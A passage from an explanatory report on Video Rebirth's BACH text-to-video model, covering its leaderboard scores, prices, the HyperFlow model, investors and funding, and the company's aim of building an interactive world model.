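It is less clear who voted on BACH. In June, Artificial Analysis still described its rankings as based on "blind user votes". By October, it said that its silent image-to-video scores included only public votes cast before 1 January 2026, alongside votes from private evaluators. No source confirms that the text-to-video board followed the same rule in May, but if it did, all the votes on BACH came from private evaluators, because the preview appeared in April.

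The scale has also changed. Under v2.1, Artificial Analysis fixes Kling 3.0 at 1,000 points and measures every other model relative to it. In May, Kling 3.0 had 1,250 points and BACH had 1,227. Subtracting 250 from every May score would put BACH at 977 and HappyHorse at 1,105. Those would not be v2.1 scores, though, because the prompts, the clips and some of the competing models are different. Votes on the older test sets no longer count.

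The change explains why later scores can look low. *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 新浪科技, reports that a model called Utopai X took second place in late September with 1,150 points, 77 fewer than BACH had in sixth place in May. If Kling 3.0 was already at 1,000 on that board, voters would be expected to prefer Utopai X to Kling about 70 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for BACH in May.

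### BACH's place after May

In August, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke counted nine Chinese models among the ranking's top ten for text-to-video, The Next Web reports. Google's Gemini Omni Flash was first, followed by MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0, two versions each of Wan, HappyHorse and Kling, and SkyReels. The nine Chinese models came from five companies, with Alibaba making both Wan and HappyHorse.

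BACH is not on the list, but the count almost certainly used the table for videos with sound. invideo's *Best AI video model* (2026), a vendor's guide from the same month, gives the same three leaders for that table in the same order: Gemini Omni Flash with 1,245 points, MiniMax H3 with 1,242 and Seedance 2.0 with 1,225.

The absence of xAI also suggests that the August top ten came from the with-audio board. On the silent board in June, xAI's Grok Imagine scored 1,233, between Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni, so a top ten from that board with two Kling models would probably have included Grok. With sound, Grok was eleventh in June, well behind both Kling models. BACH was not on the with-audio board at that time, so its absence from the August list is not evidence of whether people still liked its pictures.

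Other rankings are no more informative. No Video Rebirth model appears in the top 13 rows of Arena's September text-to-video table or among the models named on the October board for image-to-video with audio. Searches found no copy of the silent text-to-video table from after May that extends far enough to show BACH. Artificial Analysis says a few models left the leaderboard in the move to v2.1 but does not name them in its description of the method. It also limits the benchmark to models that are, or will be, publicly available through an API. It is therefore unknown whether BACH still has a rank in December 2026.

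BACH had probably lost sixth place by August. That month, Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax H3 both outscored Seedance 2.0 on the text-to-video board with sound and on the silent image-to-video board. If they also outscored it on the silent text-to-video board, and BACH was still behind the five models that beat it in May, BACH could have ranked no higher than eighth.

A model's debut rank can also fall without any change to the model. The invideo guide mentions a model that entered in first place in June with about 1,473 points and had dropped to fourth with about 1,328 by August. The later figures match those of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on the silent image-to-video board. The guide does not explain the drop, which could reflect further votes or a recalculation of the scores.

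## Price, customers, funding and the plan for a world model

Individual users pay for BACH with credits or a subscription at bach.art. Video Rebirth also offers companies protected environments to work in and an API that lets their software request videos. Searches found no price list for any of these.

### What a finished film costs

PixVerse's copy of the Artificial Analysis table from 9 May lists the API price of the BACH preview as "Coming soon". The Forbes article that Karmi reposted in Arabic on 25 June describes BACH as the cheapest per minute of video among the top ten models, but the Arabic text doesn't give a figure. Video Rebirth may have set an API price in the nearly seven weeks between those dates, or Forbes may have worked from the price of credits.

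The claim implies a rough upper limit on BACH's price. In June, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok Imagine, fourth on the silent leaderboard, at $4.20 a minute. If Forbes compared prices on the same basis, a minute of BACH cost less than $4.20 and a 30-second film less than $2.10. The two highest-ranked models, HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0, had no API price at the time, so the comparison was easier to win than it sounds.

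These are prices in dollars per minute of video for the five models that beat BACH in May and for some newer competitors. The June figures come from the text-to-video board with sound, and Artificial Analysis' October figures come from the image-to-video board with sound. On both boards, the price is for a minute of 1080p video on the developer's own API at default settings.

| Model | June 2026 | October 2026 |
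|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Coming soon | 14.40 |
| Seedance 2.0 | No API | 22.45 |
| Kling 3.0 (1080p) | 20.16 | 10.08 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (1080p) | 16.80 | 8.40 |
| Grok Imagine | 4.20 | 15.00 (version 1.5) |
| Seedance 2.5 | – | 34.12 |
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | – | 4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | – | 2.55 |

The listed prices of both Kling models fell by exactly half, either because Kuaishou cut them or because the default settings changed. A claim to be the cheapest in June is therefore weak evidence about prices in December, especially with FLUX 3 Max priced at $2.55.

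The price of one generation is also not the price of a usable film. Suppose a film has n shots, each shot comes out well with probability r, and the user has to regenerate the whole film if any shot fails. If the failures are independent, the average cost is

cost = (price per minute × length in minutes) / rⁿ

For a 30-second film with six shots, at the $4.20 limit for BACH and at the price of Seedance 2.5, which can also generate 30 seconds at once, this gives:

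| Chance that a shot is good | Chance that the film is good | Average attempts | At $4.20 a minute | At $34.12 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 1.9 | $3.95 | $32 |
| 80% | 26% | 3.8 | $8.01 | $65 |
| 70% | 12% | 8.5 | $17.85 | $145 |

The success rates are illustrative, because nobody has published one for BACH. At an 80 percent success rate per shot, a user who wanted a 95 percent chance of at least one good film would need to budget for ten attempts, or $21. If the same user could redo single shots, the average cost of a good film would fall from $8.01 to about $2.63. It therefore matters to buyers whether Montage can regenerate one shot without the others, which Video Rebirth did not specify at launch.

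Even the $145 in the table is far less than a film crew costs. A professional's time spent checking each attempt for a changed face or a missing shot could easily cost more than the generation.

### HyperFlow, a second product

No current price was found for BACH. The only Video Rebirth model with one is Hyperflow H3, released in September 2026, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* lists at $9.00 a minute. It is an adaptation of MiniMax H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*, MiniMax H3 has 33 billion parameters and generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. MiniMax published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so other developers can modify it.

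Video Rebirth's *hyperflow*, the model's download page, describes an eight-step version of H3. The page's tags include distillation and LoRA. In distillation, developers train a model to reach in a few large steps the result that normally takes many small ones. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction for each chosen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but a rank-32 correction needs only 320,000. A team of 30 can afford to train a correction of that size much more easily than a new 33-billion-parameter model.

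In the image-to-video ranking with sound, HyperFlow scored 1,120 points and the original H3 scored 1,133, a gap well within the margin of error. Those scores predict that voters comparing the two would choose HyperFlow 48 percent of the time, so the shortcut seems to have reduced quality only a little. The third-placed open model, LTX-2.5 Fast, was 208 points behind HyperFlow.

HyperFlow's price is nearly twice H3's $4.80, although fewer steps should make it cheaper to run. Resolution may account for part of the difference, since the H3 entry is for 768p and Artificial Analysis uses 1080p where a developer offers it.

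This work shows that Video Rebirth can speed up a large video model without much loss, which its longer-term plan requires. It is not evidence of how the company built BACH, which was on the market before H3 appeared in July. The licence is a drawback because it does not cover the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea unless MiniMax gives separate permission, and several of Video Rebirth's investors are based in the United States or South Korea.

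### Customers, likenesses and rights

Video Rebirth said at launch that companies were already testing BACH in pilot projects, but it did not name them, and searches have found no named customer since. Forbes describes the target market as companies in advertising, entertainment, film and games. Its article includes a demonstration beer advertisement made with BACH, which does not establish that a brewer paid for it.

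The closest Video Rebirth has to a named customer is CJ Group, a South Korean food and entertainment conglomerate whose affiliate HIVEN has invested in the company. In Pulse 2.0's article on the March funding, *Video Rebirth*, HIVEN director Bookyung Kim expects "meaningful collaboration opportunities" with CJ businesses such as the studio CJ ENM. She describes these as opportunities to explore together, not as a contract.

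A studio or advertiser would also need to know who may appear in a film, who owns the result and whether others can identify it as AI-generated. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 blocks real faces and puts an invisible watermark in its videos. Such a watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect. It helps trace a video after publication but does not stop anyone from making it.

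BACH could not copy the block on faces without losing its main selling point, because Montage starts from photographs of the people in the film. An advertiser might upload a photograph of an actor under contract, while someone else might upload one of a former partner, and the software may not be able to distinguish the two cases. Video Rebirth would have to ask for proof of consent, compare uploads with a list of protected people or rely on complaints.

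Searches found no public description of how the company handles this, or of any watermark in BACH's films, though the terms of use on its website may cover both. The MindStudio testers made celebrity likenesses, so the version they used did not block every famous face. It is also unclear who owns the finished films and whether the company had permission to use its training data. A film studio would normally want a written guarantee on both before using BACH in a release.

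### Who has invested, and why

Video Rebirth has raised $80 million in a two-part seed round. It announced the first $50 million in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent AI Veteran Raises Funds for Rival to OpenAI Sora* (2025) names Qiming Venture Partners, a Shanghai venture capital firm, and the South Korean game maker Actoz Soft among the investors. The company added $30 million in March 2026. Pulse 2.0 explains that the $80 million in that month's headlines includes the earlier $50 million.

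The company did not disclose its valuation. Forbes lists the company's investors as Qiming, Actoz, AMD Ventures (the American chip maker's investment arm), Hyundai's ZER01NE, HIVEN and the Hong Kong private equity firm Gaw Capital.

They gave quite different reasons in March. Kim was interested in new ways to make dramas, films and music. Keith Noh of ZER01NE wants to use the technology to train "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, inside realistic digital worlds. Peter Lim of Feedback Ventures mentioned opportunities in industries that depend on simulation. Sagi Paz, the head of AMD Ventures, praised the company's approach to building world models through video and said AMD would supply its computing infrastructure over the long term.

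Video Rebirth already sells BACH, which a film studio could use. The other three investors' reasons for investing depend largely on a world model that the company has not released. AMD also has a commercial interest, because a company that trains and runs video models on AMD hardware is a customer as well as an investment.

The $80 million seed round is large, but it is a small budget for this field. According to Forbes, training an advanced video model costs tens of millions of dollars, and running one costs even more. At $20 million per training run, $80 million would pay for four runs and leave nothing for salaries or serving customers. The team has about 30 people in Singapore and Hong Kong.

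PixVerse raised $439 million in a single round, more than five times as much as Video Rebirth has raised in total. Odyssey, which develops interactive world models, raised $310 million. Two other world-model companies, World Labs and AMI Labs, raised a combined $2.64 billion between February and August, according to Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026).

In June, Video Rebirth told Forbes that it was raising another round in July but declined to give details. Searches found no announcement of that round by early December. The company may have closed it privately, postponed it or failed to find investors on acceptable terms.

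Bloomberg introduced Video Rebirth in November 2025 as a rival to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. TechNode's *OpenAI Shut Down Sora. Kuaishou Is Betting Bigger on Kling* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had closed Sora while Kuaishou was increasing its commitment to Kling. Sora's closure removed a strong competitor, but the remaining ones include companies that can fund a video model from their other businesses.

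### Why Liu wants a world model

Liu sees BACH as a step toward a world model. "Video generation is the most direct pathway to building interactive world models," he said in Video Rebirth's November 2025 release. In June, he told Forbes that the company generates video to build a world model. He also predicted that within three years (by about June 2029), Video Rebirth would prove that the physical world can be simulated in real time.

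The usual argument for this route is that training videos show an enormous variety of physical events, from doors opening to milk spilling, so a model can learn from them without anyone writing down the laws behind them. To continue a video of a rolling ball correctly, a model has to track where the ball is, how fast it is moving and what happens when it goes behind a chair. Training that rewards accurate video should therefore also reward internal representations of objects and motion. Developers can then add controls to a model that already contains much of what a simulator needs.

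Selling video also brings in money while Video Rebirth works towards a world model. Wei Fang, an investment manager at Hyundai Cradle, a programme of ZER01NE, told Forbes that video generation was one of the clearest and most practical routes to world models.

Liu added an important qualification in the same sentence as his claim about the pathway, namely that the industry's "scaling laws are not yet solved". A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add computing power or data. It often has the form

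error ≈ E + a · C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing and E is the error that no amount of computing removes. If b is 0.1, ten times as much computing cuts the removable part of the error by only about a fifth. A company that does not know a, b and E for physical accuracy cannot tell whether a larger video model would become a good simulator or just a more attractive generator. With $80 million, Video Rebirth can't afford many wrong guesses.

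### What a video generator lacks

An ordinary video generator learns the distribution of complete clips for a given text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | text)

An interactive world model has to predict the next moment from what has happened so far and from what the user has just done:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the picture at time t and aₜ is the action, such as a key press or a robot's movement. In a BACH film, the woman in the red coat opens the blue door because the shot list requires it, whereas the user of a world model might make her push the door and, if it is locked, walk round to a window.

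A model that generates a whole clip at once cannot respond to a user's actions, because the ending is fixed by the time the user sees anything. NVIDIA's *FlashDreams*, a software library for running world models, describes a cycle in which the application keeps receiving inputs and sensor readings while the model carries its state forward and streams new pictures back.

The model also has to learn the effects of actions, but most videos do not record which actions were taken. A video of a car turning left, for example, does not include the angle of the steering wheel. Developers can collect records of actions from games and robots, or train a second model to infer the actions from video. Fortune (2026) lists data among the main constraints on world models, because video is harder to collect, label and train on than text.

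A world model needs memory. If the user opens a door, looks away for a minute and turns back, the door should still be open. One solution is to let the model attend to everything it has generated, but this soon requires too much computation. At HunyuanVideo 1.5's compression, an hour of 1080p video takes up nearly 220 million latent positions, compared with 1.8 million for 30 seconds.

*Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) presents a streaming video model whose limited memory stores the past at several levels of detail. Users can change the prompt while it runs. According to its developers, it generates video for about an hour without evident drift in quality or colour. That is much longer than any BACH film. But a simulator also has to keep track of things that may not be visible, such as whether a door is locked.

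A world model running at 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds to generate each frame. If it compresses time by 4 to 1, it generates four frames together and has 67 milliseconds for all four. Fifty rounds of noise removal would leave 1.3 milliseconds for each run of the network, while eight would leave 8.3. Work like HyperFlow is therefore useful for a world model too, though HyperFlow still generates ordinary clips.

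A high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick response, because a system can display 60 frames a second and still show the effect of a key press half a second late.

Real-time operation also requires a lot of hardware. Odyssey's Oliver Cameron told Fortune that each user of Odyssey 2 through its API needs an Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000. Over four years of constant use, that price works out to only about $1.14 an hour, but a provider needs enough chips for its busiest moment. At that price, all of Video Rebirth's $80 million would buy 2,000 chips, enough for 2,000 people at a time, with no money left for electricity or staff.

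Other developers have already overcome much of the speed problem. LingBot-World 2.0, released in July 2026, a month after Forbes published Liu's three-year forecast, streams interactive 720p video at 60 frames a second. Others have largely done what Video Rebirth is predicting if "simulating the physical world in real time" means producing interactive video fast enough, but the forecast is far more ambitious if it means correctly predicting what real objects would do. Liu did not specify which scenes the model would have to simulate, for how long or how accurately, so people could easily disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

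Features built for Montage would help with only part of building a world model. A simulated world has no cuts, and a user's actions replace the shot list. But keeping a room the same when the camera shows it from a new angle is useful in both Montage and a world model.

### Does realistic video require an understanding of physics?

The main doubt about Liu's approach is that a model can learn how events look without learning what causes them. Such a model may do well on scenes that resemble its training videos but fail when a user does something unusual, which is when a simulator is most useful.

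Techstrong makes the same distinction between a convincing video and a system that understands consequences. It reports that the highest paired score on a 2026 what-if benchmark was 52 percent, and says of the investment boom that "the money is arriving before the definition has settled."

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. His company, AMI Labs, is instead developing models that predict a more abstract description of the scene. He says in an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) that the company's prototypes already recognize impossible events in a video, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. This is his own account, and spotting an impossible event is easier than predicting the right one. But it is a more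 direct test of physical knowledge than asking people which of two videos they like.

Supporters of video generation can reply that physical errors are a matter of degree and have become less common as models improved. Large video encoders also contain information about speed and acceleration, which suggests that training on video produces some physical knowledge. LeCun's objection about wasted effort is weaker against a model that works on compressed latents, because they leave out some of the fine detail. A simulator can also be useful without being right about everything, like the simplified models engineers rely on.

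The accuracy a world model needs depends on its use. Actoz Soft could build a game on physics that merely looks plausible, and realistic gravity would make some games duller. Hyundai's use requires much more accuracy. A car braking from 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, needs about 14 metres to stop. If a generated world behaved as though the coefficient were 0.9, the car would stop in about 11. Few viewers would notice the difference, but a driving system trained in that world would learn to brake three metres too late.
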